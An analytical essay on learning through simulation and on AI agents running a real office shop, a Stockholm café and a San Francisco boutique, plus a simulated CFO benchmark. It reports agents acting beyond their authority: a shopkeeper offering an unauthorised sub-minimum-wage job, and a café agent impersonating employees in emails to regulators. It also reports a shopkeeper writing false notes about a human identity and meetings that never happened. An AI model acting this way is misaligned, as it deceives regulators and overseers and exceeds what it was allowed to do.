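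A simulator's fidelity depends on the task. A rubber arm with a well-placed vein is a faithful model for inserting a needle but useless for practising how to break bad news. Cook and colleagues meant to compare simulators by fidelity but gave up because they could not rate it reliably. A simulator needs to reproduce the valid cues for the decision being practised and respond correctly to what the learner does. Realistic skin adds nothing if the learner is deciding which drug to give. A missing cue can do harm because the learner practises without it, and a false cue can do harm because the learner comes to rely on it. In one of the few studies where simulation training did not help, the researchers doubted that their simulator was accurate.

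The choice of cases seems to matter more. *Comparative effectiveness of instructional design features in simulation-based education* (2013), a later review by Cook's group, pooled 289 studies that compared one way of using simulation with another. Trainees gained 0.68 standard deviations more in skill when the tasks covered a range of difficulty. Repeated practice had an effect of the same size, but only seven studies tested it. These comparisons are more informative than those in the earlier review, where programmes that differed in one respect usually differed in many others. The earlier review found that programmes with a lot of feedback often had smaller effects. Cook's group did not expect this result and warned against taking it at face value.

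Good simulation training also includes debriefing, a structured discussion after the exercise. A facilitator reviews with learners what they noticed and why they acted as they did, and asks how they would handle a similar case. The nursing schools sent staff to three training sessions on running scenarios and debriefings, and team leaders kept checking their work. Hayden and colleagues believe this was essential to the result. They could be right, but every school used the same method, so the trial cannot separate its effect from that of the simulations.

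### The beer game

One of the oldest simulators for managers shows what happens when people practise with clear results but no explanation. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the beer distribution game to teach management students how delays affect a business. Four players run the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a supply chain. Each week, each player receives beer from their supplier, ships what their customer has ordered and decides how much more to order. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. The players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

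Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks, then eight a week until the game ends. Orders take several weeks to arrive, and this delay is enough to cause chaos.

In a simplified example with one shop, the manager aims to keep 12 cases of beer in stock, and orders take three weeks to arrive. Weekly sales have just risen from four cases to eight. Each week the manager orders enough to replace that week's sales, plus whatever would bring the stock back to 12, but forgets about the beer already on its way.

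| Week | Delivery | Sales | Stock after sales | New order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 6 | 20 | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| 7 | 16 | 8 | 32 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 0 |

Customers buy exactly eight cases of beer every week. In weeks 2 to 4 the manager keeps ordering to fill a gap that orders already placed will fill. The beer then arrives all at once, and the manager orders nothing for four weeks. By week 12 the shelves are empty again, and in week 13 the manager orders 24 cases.

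A manager who counted the beer on its way would order 20 cases in week 1 and eight every week after. The stock would still fall to zero in week 3, because nothing ordered after the rise could arrive until week 4, but it would return to 12 cases that week and stay there.

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed 11 games with 44 players, ranging from undergraduates to senior executives. On average, teams ran up ten times the costs that a simple ordering rule would have produced with the same information. Swings in orders grew along the supply chain because each player reacted to the exaggerated orders of the one before. Customers raised their purchases by only four cases, but factory orders climbed from four to an average peak of 32. Sterman excluded games with badly kept records, which tended to be the worst ones, so typical results may be a little worse than these.

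He then estimated the rule that each player seemed to follow:

order = expected sales + α × (target − stock − β × goods on order).

α is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week, and β is the share of the goods on order that the player takes into account. The best value of β is 1, and the forgetful shop manager's is 0. The players averaged 0.34, and only five of the 44 had a value above two thirds. One player at a factory ignored the goods on order and ended up ordering 50 cases a week. Another, whose customer's orders swung even more wildly, took all the goods on order into account and placed steadier orders than the ones coming in.

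After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a large rise followed by a collapse, and some refused to believe the true figures. The players had caused the swings themselves but blamed customers, which makes the game a wicked setting in Hogarth's sense. Many said they needed better forecasts, but a perfect forecast would not help a manager who forgets what is on order.

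Sterman therefore doubted that experience alone would cure the error. Later work largely supports him. In another MIT experiment, people ran a simulated market for a new product several times. Their results improved but stayed well short of what was possible, and experience did not reduce the harm from delays and other complications. Diana Wu and Elena Katok found that practice at the beer game steadied a team's orders only when the players could also work out a strategy together. A career in management does not seem to prevent the error either. In games held over ten years, managers of farms, ranches and natural resources did at least as badly as typical players, and younger players adjusted better once stock had piled up.

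Practice helped more in the sped-up newsvendor task, where each result followed directly from one order, than in the beer game. There, an order placed in week 2 causes trouble in week 7, after the player has placed four more orders and other people have reacted to them.

Teachers usually add the missing explanation. Goodwin and Franklin (1994), in *The Beer Distribution Game*, describe using the game with managers and then going over the results to connect them with problems at work. This is a sensible use of a memorable failure, but it doesn't show whether the managers later order any better. Business games in general lack this evidence because, while a hospital can count complications, a firm's profits depend on so much else that the effect of a two-day course is very hard to detect.

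### Learning from experts' choices

ShadowBox is a training method that emphasises explanation. Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, devised it to prepare officers for events such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. Trainees read a realistic scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank a few actions, goals or cues to watch, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why, and note anything the experts considered that they themselves missed. The experts don't have to be present, which helps because good ones are scarce and often poor at explaining what they know.

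Hintze tested the method on 29 newly promoted fire lieutenants. After one day, those who had seen the experts' answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the panel, and those who had worked through the same scenarios without the answers scored 73.6. He did not adjust for the two groups' starting scores.

*The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) reports a study of about 60 US Marines who practised dealing with foreign civilians. Marines who saw an expert panel's reasoning agreed with the panel's first choice on 46% of decisions in their first scenario and 59% in their fourth, three hours later. A comparison group that never saw the reasoning finished at 44%. Agreement also rose from 48% to 58% among 30 young army officers who used a shorter version on tablets, but that test had no comparison group.

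These gains came quickly and from little more than text, which is further evidence that realism is not essential. But the gains are in agreement with a panel, so the choice of panel matters. The researchers began with eight experts and excluded five whose answers did not fit the approach they wanted to teach, which was to win civilians' trust. The Marines may have learned to see the scenarios as the remaining three did, or simply learned which kind of answer the panel preferred. Klein and Borders, who both worked for companies that develop such training, acknowledge that they do not know whether closer agreement improves performance on the job. The scenarios are also scripted, so trainees never see the consequences of a bad choice, whereas beer game players see little but the consequences of their choices.

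### What any learner should expect

Simulated practice should work best for skills whose cues the designers understand and can reproduce, such as carrying out a procedure or recognising a known emergency and responding in time. The first hours should bring the largest gains, and after that new kinds of case should help more than repeats. Lower costs make it worth practising for longer but do not remove the limit on what simulation can teach. Even if the Link trainer had cost nothing, the Illinois students would still have needed nearly 38 hours in the air. The same limit may apply to an AI agent that can practise almost endlessly.

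A learner's simulator score will probably overstate its skill elsewhere, especially if the test resembles the practice. When results arrive late or depend on other people's reactions, repeated practice may only reinforce a wrong explanation. The learner then needs help tracing results back to the decisions that caused them, such as a debriefing, an expert's reasoning or a record of orders not yet delivered.

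Trainees still need real cases to learn cues that nobody has thought to include in a simulator, and to experience the responsibility of acting when no instructor has chosen the problem. Only real cases can show where the simulator was wrong. Neither the Illinois experiment nor the nursing trial tested training without them. Every student pilot flew for dozens of hours, and even the nurses who trained most in simulation spent half their clinical hours with patients.

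## AI managers in real shops and a café

Andon Labs first tested language models on a simulated vending-machine business called Vending-Bench. In 2025 the company and Anthropic set up a real one, Project Vend, to see whether the results carried over. Andon Labs has since put agents in charge of a café in Stockholm and a boutique in San Francisco. All three businesses ran on general-purpose models that nobody had trained to run a shop, so they show how well an agent manages without practice, using what it has read, a set of tools and its own notes.

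### A shop in an office

The first shop was a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with baskets on top and a tablet where customers paid. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. It could search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the fridge and, without telling the agent, also acted as the wholesaler.

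Anthropic reported in June 2025 that the agent was good at finding things. When someone asked for a brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. It also took up a customer's suggestion to sell unusual items by pre-order. But the shop lost money, and the agent often already had the information it needed to do better.

One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US. The agent had the offer in writing and could look up the price, so it only had to compare two numbers, but it replied that it would keep the request in mind for future stock decisions. It also sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept that price after a customer pointed this out.

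The agent's most expensive mistake was selling metal cubes at a loss. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others then wanted metal cubes too. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, then bought a large number. The resulting losses caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Anthropic attributed many such mistakes to poor tools and loose instructions.

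Customers also talked the agent into discounts and free goods. One employee asked why it gave staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff. At that discount, a $3 drink that costs the shop $2 earns 25 cents instead of $1. The agent said the employee had made an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, so it evidently could understand the problem when someone described it. Within days, however, it was offering the codes again. Anthropic suspects that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. A shopkeeper must also weigh the customer's satisfaction against profit.

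### What turned the losses around

By December 2025 the shop had branches in New York and London, and few weeks ended in a loss. Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, rewritten the instructions, added tools and brought in two more agents. These changes overlapped, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the improvement, though Anthropic's report on the second phase gives some clues.

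Several of the new tools addressed known mistakes. The stock system now always showed what the agent had paid for each item, which made it easier to avoid selling at a loss. Payment links let the agent collect money before placing an order. It also gained a web browser for comparing suppliers, a database of customers and orders, and a way to set itself reminders.

Anthropic counts fixed procedures among the most effective changes. When a customer asked for a new product, the agent now had to check the price and delivery time before it answered. It then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. The better research tools also helped. But the agent had been able to search the web from the start and had quoted prices for metal cubes without doing so, which suggests that the instruction to check itself mattered.

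Supervision by another agent helped much less. Anthropic appointed a "CEO" agent to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop the whole sale, while a discount costs only part of it. The CEO refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite its CEO, which ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots. An agent that designed and sold custom merchandise was more useful, partly because it left the shopkeeper free to concentrate on food and drink.

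The contribution of the better models is the hardest to isolate, because customers were also growing tired of pressing for deals while those models were being introduced. Profits on some tungsten cubes may not reflect a lesson learned either, since they became much easier to make after Andon Labs bought a laser engraver and stopped paying others to add logos.

The agents still handled unfamiliar situations badly, including two in which the procedure for quoting prices was no help. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both the shopkeeper and the CEO were ready to go ahead until someone told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When another employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered that employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. The shopkeeper also had no authority to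 hire anyone.

Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded a vending agent in their newsroom to give away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The office business apparently kept improving. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after six months it was doing so well that it had become a bit boring, and that after a year he did not think humans could do much better. That may be true of a snack fridge, but Anthropic's reports don't compare the agent with a human shopkeeper.

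### A café with no stove

Running the café was a much harder job. Andon Labs signed a lease in Stockholm and handed the business to an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Andon Labs told it to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details itself. Human baristas made and served the coffee and took instructions from Mona over Slack. The café opened in mid-April 2026.

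The agent handled much of the setting up well. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs's account of the first permit application, which the police sent back. It included the agent's own sketch of a street it had never seen.

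The café took 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. But Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reported in May that less than $5,000 remained of the original budget, which Landymore puts at $21,000. Sales had come to only about $5,700 by then. Some of the money had gone on one-off opening costs, but some had gone on supplies that the café could not use.

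In the first week, the agent ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The agent may not have had a clear picture of the kitchen when it ordered the eggs. The canned tomatoes are harder to excuse, because it ordered them for sandwiches and missed that they would make bad ones.

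The agent also bought useful things in absurd quantities, including 3,000 nitrile gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits for a café with a handful of staff. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". On days when the agent missed the bakery's deadline, the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu.

Andon Labs blames the limited context window for such mistakes. That could well explain why the agent bought some supplies twice, but it is a poor explanation for the eggs and the tomatoes. The agent had little history to forget in the first week, when it dealt with the eggs, and it remembered the problem with the tomatoes but chose a bad solution. The context window also doesn't fully explain the missed bread deadlines, because an agent can remember every earlier order and still fail to place today's if nothing prompts it to act in time.

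Other people had to deal with the agent's mistakes. After making one, it often sent suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel an order. PYMNTS reports that it also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Willison objects that the suppliers and the police never agreed to take part in an experiment, and argues that a person should approve anything an agent sends to outsiders. Such approval seems a reasonable requirement for a test run in public, though it would make it harder to see what the agent does when left alone.

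### How an order drops out of the context window

If the agent's context window holds 200,000 tokens, and the café's emails, chats and stock reports add up to 20,000 tokens a day, the window is full after ten days. On day 11 the software must delete or shorten the oldest text to make room.

If the agent ordered gloves on day 1, the confirmation may now be gone. When a barista writes that the box by the sink is nearly empty, the agent has no sign that thousands more are in the cupboard, so ordering gloves seems the obvious choice. Players in the beer game similarly reordered beer that was already on its way. They had to learn to account for the beer on order, but the agent first needs to know how much it has already ordered.

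Notes are supposed to preserve information that is no longer in the agent's context window. The agent writes "3,000 gloves ordered on 20 April" in a separate file and opens the file before ordering more. Anthropic gave its shopkeeper a notes tool because the shop's full history would have overwhelmed the context window. For a note to work, the agent must write down the right thing, open the file at the right moment and act on what it finds. An order form that always displays the current stock is more dependable because the agent doesn't have to remember to look. The purchase prices that Anthropic added in the second phase worked this way.

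Some memory lapses probably have another cause. The agent gave up a chess game against Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista at the café, after a few moves because it couldn't remember where the pieces were. A few chess moves take up very little text, so they should have fitted in the context window. The agent more likely had trouble working out the position from the moves, which a larger window wouldn't fix.

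### After the switch to GPT-5.5

By June Andon Labs had moved the café's agent to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two models ran the business. For Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), a columnist visited and found a screen on the wall showing that 300,000 kronor, or about $28,000, had shrunk to 18,486 since mid-March. (The starting sum is larger than the one in earlier reports.)

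Grzelczak said the agent had been more flexible when it ran on Gemini. Now it checked supplies down to the box, and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some. But when the columnist asked for a cinnamon bun, the café had none because the agent hadn't ordered any. Most of the menu was unavailable.

Lost sales of this kind, like those missed when bread runs out by noon, are harder to see than waste. An agent that judged its orders only by waste would conclude it was doing better.

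The comparison between the models isn't fair, though. Gemini started with a full budget and an empty café, while GPT-5.5 was running a stocked café with about 6% of the money left. A careful human manager might also have cut the orders.

The agent made other mistakes that had little to do with stock. It booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for five o'clock on a Sunday morning, when the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. It had the time and place of both, but did not account for who else needed to know or be there. It could take advice, however, and agreed to stop making sandwiches in advance when Grzelczak pointed out that they were going off before anyone bought them.

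By November the café had too few customers for even perfect bread orders to save it. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more. Ten customers spending 80 kronor each would bring in 800 kronor, which wouldn't pay a barista for a full day.

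### The forgotten handbook

Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. The shop, Andon Market, sells books, candles, prints and games, and Luna supervises it through security cameras, email and a phone line. Stan says Luna runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, but The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) names the later Claude Opus 4.8.

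The shop opened in April 2026, and the agent forgot to schedule any staff for the second day. Moneywise also describes a phone interview in which the agent explained why it had chosen a particular brand of tea, although the shop doesn't sell tea. Minutes after the call, the agent emailed to admit the mistake, adding, "I don't know why I said that."

After five months the balance had fallen to $61,186, according to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026). That is a loss of nearly $7,800 a month. At that rate the money would run out in about eight more months, well before the lease ends.

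The best-documented decision at the shop concerns an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Before hiring this person, the agent had written a staff handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The employee was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. If those nine shifts fell within 30 days and the lateness was unexcused, a warning was due by then.

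The agent knew about the lateness as it happened. Once, the employee was working alone and opened the shop 68 minutes late. TechFeed reports that the agent formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. The employee had also bought personal snacks on the company card and left the shop floor without permission. According to Stan, the agent issued warnings and arranged extra training over several months but took no action on the employee's contract.

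Andon Labs's explanation is that the handbook had disappeared from the agent's memory. The agent recommended dismissal only after the company told it to search its memory thoroughly for the guidelines and to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The agent had therefore seen each late arrival and had once written a clear rule about lateness, but it did not connect them. Even without the handbook, 17 late arrivals in 23 shifts should have made it consider whether to act. Andon Labs says that agents follow direct instructions but are poor at retaining knowledge over long periods and at acting on their own initiative. Both abilities would have to improve, because an agent that remembers a rule may still wait for someone to ask whether it applies.

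Andon Labs also replayed the case with other models. It said the most advanced ones would have reached the same decision, and weaker ones would have been more hesitant. This is useful evidence about how models decide once they are asked the question. But asking whether someone is really the right fit hints at the answer, and the shop's agent had considered dismissal only after being asked that.

The agent's leniency did not seem to bother its staff. One told Pirate Wires (2026) that the job was the easiest he had ever had, with "a damn near non-entity" as his boss. He was more worried that the agent was not running the shop profitably.

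### Do notes help an agent learn?

The evidence from these shops on how agents use their own notes is discouraging. The agent didn't use the handbook for weeks, even though it had written the handbook itself and the contents were accurate and relevant. The office shopkeeper could also keep notes, but it went back to offering discount codes within days of announcing that it would abolish them.

Notes can also be false. On 31 March 2025 the office shopkeeper described a conversation with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected, its notes recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to the notes, it learned there that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke.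 Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode. A false note like this is dangerous because it can outlast the conversation that produced it, and the agent can later treat it as fact.

People wrote most of the lessons that lasted in the office shop. Anthropic's staff did much of the learning for the agent. They studied the losses, worked out that it was quoting prices too hastily, and added a procedure to its instructions. They compare such procedures to institutional memory, which keeps new employees from repeating old mistakes.

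An instruction can work better than a note, perhaps because it can fail at fewer steps. Suppose an agent writes down a useful lesson 80% of the time, opens the file when it matters 50% of the time, and follows what it reads 90% of the time. If these chances are independent, the lesson affects its behaviour in 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36% of cases. If the software shows the agent each note whenever it is relevant, the figure doubles to 72%. If a person also makes sure the lesson gets written down, it rises to 90%. These percentages are invented, but in all three businesses the agents often failed to bring up the right information at the right time.

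To find out whether an agent improves through its notes, someone would have to give it the same series of tasks twice, once with the notes from earlier tasks and once with an empty file. If it did better on the later tasks only when it had its notes, it would have learned something from them. Project Vend can't show whether this happened, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions while the shop was running. The café's model also changed, which causes the same problem.

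### The missing human manager

Many new cafés and boutiques lose money in their first months. To know how much of the two shops' losses was the agents' fault, Andon Labs would need to compare the agents with human managers who had the same budgets and similar premises. Andon Labs also chose the premises, so the agents are not to blame for the rent or the location. With only one café and one boutique, it is hard to separate the effects of a poor location from those of poor management.

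Some mistakes are clear without a comparison. Any competent shopkeeper would see the profit in selling a $15 drink to someone offering $100. Petersson's remark that a human manager would have dismissed the late employee much earlier is also easy to believe. It is much less clear that a human could have made the café profitable.

The customers were unusual too. Anthropic's employees tried to trick the shopkeeper for fun, and the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters were there to test it. This probably made the agents look worse than they would have with typical customers, although ordinary shops also face fraud. The café hoped to attract people curious about an AI manager, and they may stop coming once the novelty fades.

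We also can't tell from the famous mistakes how often the agents went wrong. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name, reports that the agent makes dozens of decisions a day. At 30 a day, it would make 4,500 in five months, and a dozen famous mistakes would be less than 0.3% of them. The true number of mistakes is surely higher, since nobody writes articles about small ones, such as slightly overpricing a candle. Estimating the error rate would require a complete log of decisions and someone to judge a random sample of them.

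Andon Labs also has reasons to publish the most striking stories, since funny failures and claims of success both attract attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop beyond marketing the company. Two months after Petersson told Fortune that agents were running real businesses without a single human decision-maker, his company had to remind one of its agents of its own rules, review the agent's recommendation to dismiss an employee, and carry out the dismissal.

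## AI agents and finance professionals in the same simulated company

People and AI agents can run the same simulated company, which allows the comparison with human managers that the café and the boutique lacked. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) introduced a simulator called EnterpriseArena, in which the player is the chief financial officer of a consumer lender. In the first results, from March 2026, two finance professionals and eleven language models ran the company for up to 132 months, and the professionals did far better.

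### The monthly choice

The company starts with $15 million in cash, 5,000 borrowers and no debt. Each month the player can use tools to check the cash balance, read the company's financial documents, look up market data or forecast future cash. The player then takes one of three actions: closing the books (bringing the accounts up to date), asking for money through loans or a sale of new shares, or passing. If cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run scores nothing.

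A request for new money can fail, and a successful one brings in 70% to 100% of the amount requested, one to six months later. Each successful share sale also multiplies the chance of the next one by 0.75, so a chance that starts at 80% falls to 34% after three successful sales.

Suppose the company has $15 million and is losing $4 million a month, so it will run out in the fourth month. If a request for funding has an 80% chance of success, and the money from a successful request has a 50% chance of arriving within three months, then asking now has only a 40% chance of bringing the money within three months. It is therefore safer to ask while the company still seems to have enough money.

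For companies that survive, the score is

score = 5 × revenue over the last 12 months + cash − $5,000 × number of tool calls.

The charge for tools is small. Five calls a month for the whole run would cost $3.3 million.

The economy follows the same path in every run, based on real data from 2015 to 2025 with the dates disguised. Conditions are good at first and then deteriorate, and most bankruptcies happen between months 40 and 60. Early results can mislead a passive player. The model Llama 3.3 70B, for example, never raised any money. Its cash peaked at an average of nearly $39 million, more than double the starting amount, but its companies lasted only 38 months on average.

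### The results

Both professionals survived to the end and scored an average of $152.2 million. The best model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, which survived 80% of its runs and averaged $78.8 million. Five of the eleven models went bankrupt in every run.

| Player | Survived | Average score ($m) | Money raised ($m) | Closed books (% of actions) | Asked for money (%) | Passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
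| Professionals | 100% | 152.2 | 207.1 | 94.3 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 78.8 | 92.4 | 28.1 | 13.5 | 58.4 |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 29.2 | 73.0 | 9.7 | 8.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 26.1 | 61.9 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 82.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 20.0 | 31.3 | 26.4 | 4.1 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 16.0 | 25.9 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 94.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 99.1 |

The researchers give the models' overall survival rate as 16%, but the average in their results table is 26%. The table's average includes the professionals, and the eleven models alone average 19%. The 16% would fit eight survivals in 50 runs, which is the count if Gemini 3.1 Pro is left out. Most models had five runs, but Gemini's 50% survival rate can't come from five, and the spread of its scores suggests it had only two.

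Bankruptcies greatly lower the models' averages. GLM-5 survived only one of its five runs, so its average of $29.2 million means that run scored about $146 million, close to the professionals' average. An agent could evidently perform about as well as a professional in this simulator, but not reliably.

### What the professionals did differently

The professionals built up cash during the first 20 months, to a peak of more than $150 million, so they had plenty when conditions worsened. Their balance never fell much below the $15 million they started with. They asked for money only four or five times in eleven years and succeeded about three times, raising an average of roughly $69 million each time. Qwen3.5-9B asked far more often, succeeded a similar number of times, and raised an average of about $25 million. The largest difference between the professionals and the model was the size of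 their requests.

Closing the books is the most visible difference in the table, but it may have mattered less than it appears. Claude Haiku 4.5 closed them almost as often as Qwen3.5-9B and survived only one run in five. In months when nobody needs to raise money, finance professionals may just close the books instead of passing.

The two professionals also seem to have played very differently. They raised an average of $76.0 million in debt, with a standard deviation of $107.4 million. If each played once, one borrowed nothing and the other borrowed about $152 million, since two values can be calculated from their average and standard deviation. The same arithmetic gives total fundraising of about $110 million and $304 million, and scores of about $131 million and $173 million. So beyond raising a great deal of money early, the professionals shared no single strategy that the models failed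 to match.

### Two ways to go bankrupt

The researchers describe two failed runs. In one, GPT-5.4 started with an excellent diagnosis. It made nine tool calls in the first month and found that the company had earned only $170,000 in operating cash over the past year, while lending had used up $52.1 million. It concluded that the company would soon have to slow its growth or raise capital. Then it ran a forecast that assumed a lending rate of 6%, although it had just found that market rates were much lower. The forecast showed cash doubling within a year, and the agent dropped its warning.

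It passed in each of the next 26 months and used no tools in 15 of them. Cash rose to $40.3 million by month 24 and then began to fall, but the agent didn't investigate. The company nearly ran out of money in month 34 and recovered by luck. Towards the end the agent was relying on old figures. In month 58 the company had $550,000 left, but the agent called cash "healthy" at $6.3 million, the previous month's balance. The company went bankrupt the following month.

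Qwen3.5-397B also passed almost every month, but over 33 months it ran 45 forecasts and looked up market data 46 times. It checked the company's cash only nine times and never opened the financial documents. It compared forecasts with loan growth of 0.89%, 2% and 3%, and settled on 3% while the company's loans were shrinking. None of the three monthly actions sets the growth rate, so the agent's growth strategy seems to have been only a number it entered in the forecast. It didn't ask for money until month 33, when it had $261,000 left, and the company failed before any arrived.

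In both runs, events contradicted the forecast for months. When hoses fail to turn the smoke white, a fire commander looks for another explanation. GPT-5.4 instead stopped checking its cash, and Qwen3.5-397B kept consulting the forecast rather than the accounts. A reminder to check cash might have helped GPT-5.4, but Qwen3.5-397B needed to act on what it already knew about its falling balance.

Two runs are too few to show how common these failures are. But GPT-5.4 was usually this passive, passing in 99.1% of its actions overall.

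### Is the gap human judgement?

The researchers conclude that current agents "remain far behind human judgment". The professionals clearly played better, but several factors other than judgment could explain much of the difference.

The two finance professionals who played may have already known the simulator. The experts who validated its rules had the same stated experience, more than 8 years and more than 14 years, so they may have been the same people. Someone who has reviewed the rules for raising money has an advantage over an agent that sees them for the first time. Even if they were different people, two players are too few to represent a profession.

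The agents and the professionals also differed in memory. The software wiped each agent's conversation every month and showed it only its five most recent notes, although it could search for older ones. The professionals remembered the whole game. Some of the agents' mistakes, such as quoting an old balance, may therefore be closer to the café agent's lost orders than to a misreading of the business.

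The score also favours raising large amounts of outside money. The formula counts cash from investors and lenders in full, doesn't subtract debt, and ignores the dilution of existing shareholders when the company sells new shares. The professionals sold an average of $131 million of new shares in a company whose original shares were worth $105 million. They finished with $136.7 million in cash, which makes up about 90% of their score. The rest implies yearly revenue of only about $3.1 million. GPT-5.4 repeatedly gave avoiding dilution as a goal. That is a reasonable concern in a real company, but it doesn't justify letting the company go bankrupt.

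A simple rule, such as asking for a large sum whenever markets are calm and no request is pending, might exploit this score as well as a professional could. The March study did not compare the models with such a rule. It also included no beginners, so it could not measure how much the professionals' experience helped. If finance students had also scored $150 million, the result would be little evidence of seasoned judgement. And since the economy never varied, even a perfect score would show only that a strategy suited one decade.

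The success of a small model is similarly hard to interpret. Qwen3.5-9B, with about 9 billion weights, survived four runs out of five, while its sibling Qwen3.5-397B, with 397 billion, survived one. If both were equally likely to survive, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about one time in five. Qwen3.5-9B was also the best of eleven models, and the top result among many small samples tends to overstate a model's true performance. But it did ask for money early and often, which helps in this company even if a model has no particular insight into lending.

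### Newer models and a learned routine

The revised version of *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* tested 23 models with four kinds of supporting software, and only 15.4% of runs survived. Larger models still didn't reliably beat smaller ones.

In *Procedural Graphs*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran each model more times, 50 in all, on a version of the simulator with crises in months 32, 59 and 112. Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived 44% of its runs, Grok 4.1 Fast 26%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash none. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fall from 50% to 6% may be partly due to differences between the versions, but it also shows that a couple of runs reveal little about how often a model survives. These agents' scores can't be compared with the professionals' $152.2 million because Lu and colleagues averaged the score over all the months of a run.

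They also tested whether an agent could learn the job by practising it. They gave Gemini 3.5 Flash an empty written map, to be filled with steps and advice on when to take each one and what to avoid. In each of ten rounds, the agent played 20 practice runs, and the model compared the better runs with the worse ones and proposed changes to the map. The software kept a change only if the agent did at least as well with it as without it on 20 other runs. The model's weights stayed the same, so everything the agent learned was in the map.

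After the first round, the map included instructions to check cash, forecast how long it would last, save a note and look at the market before deciding whether to raise money. Survival rose from zero to 45% in the runs used to judge changes. The second round added an instruction to read the notes at the start of each month, and survival reached 80%. A later round removed the option to pass, but survival did not change. In a final test on 20 new runs, the agent survived 17 times with the finished map and never without it.

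This is a much better result than the shop agents got from their own notes, perhaps because of how the notes reached the agent. The boutique's agent had to remember that it had a handbook. Here the software found the relevant part of the map at every step, and the model turned it into advice on what to do next. The system had also tested each change before keeping it, so a false lesson like the office shopkeeper's imaginary security meeting would have been less likely to survive.

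The improvement may not carry over to another economy, because the crises came in the same months in practice and in the final test. The method also doesn't always find a good routine. In a separate comparison with 50 runs per model, maps of this kind raised survival from 44% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 6% to 34% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini 3.5 Flash still went bankrupt every time. Giving agents summaries of their past runs raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's survival to 22%, but Grok 4.1 Fast's fell from 26% to 16%, a drop that could be due to chance.

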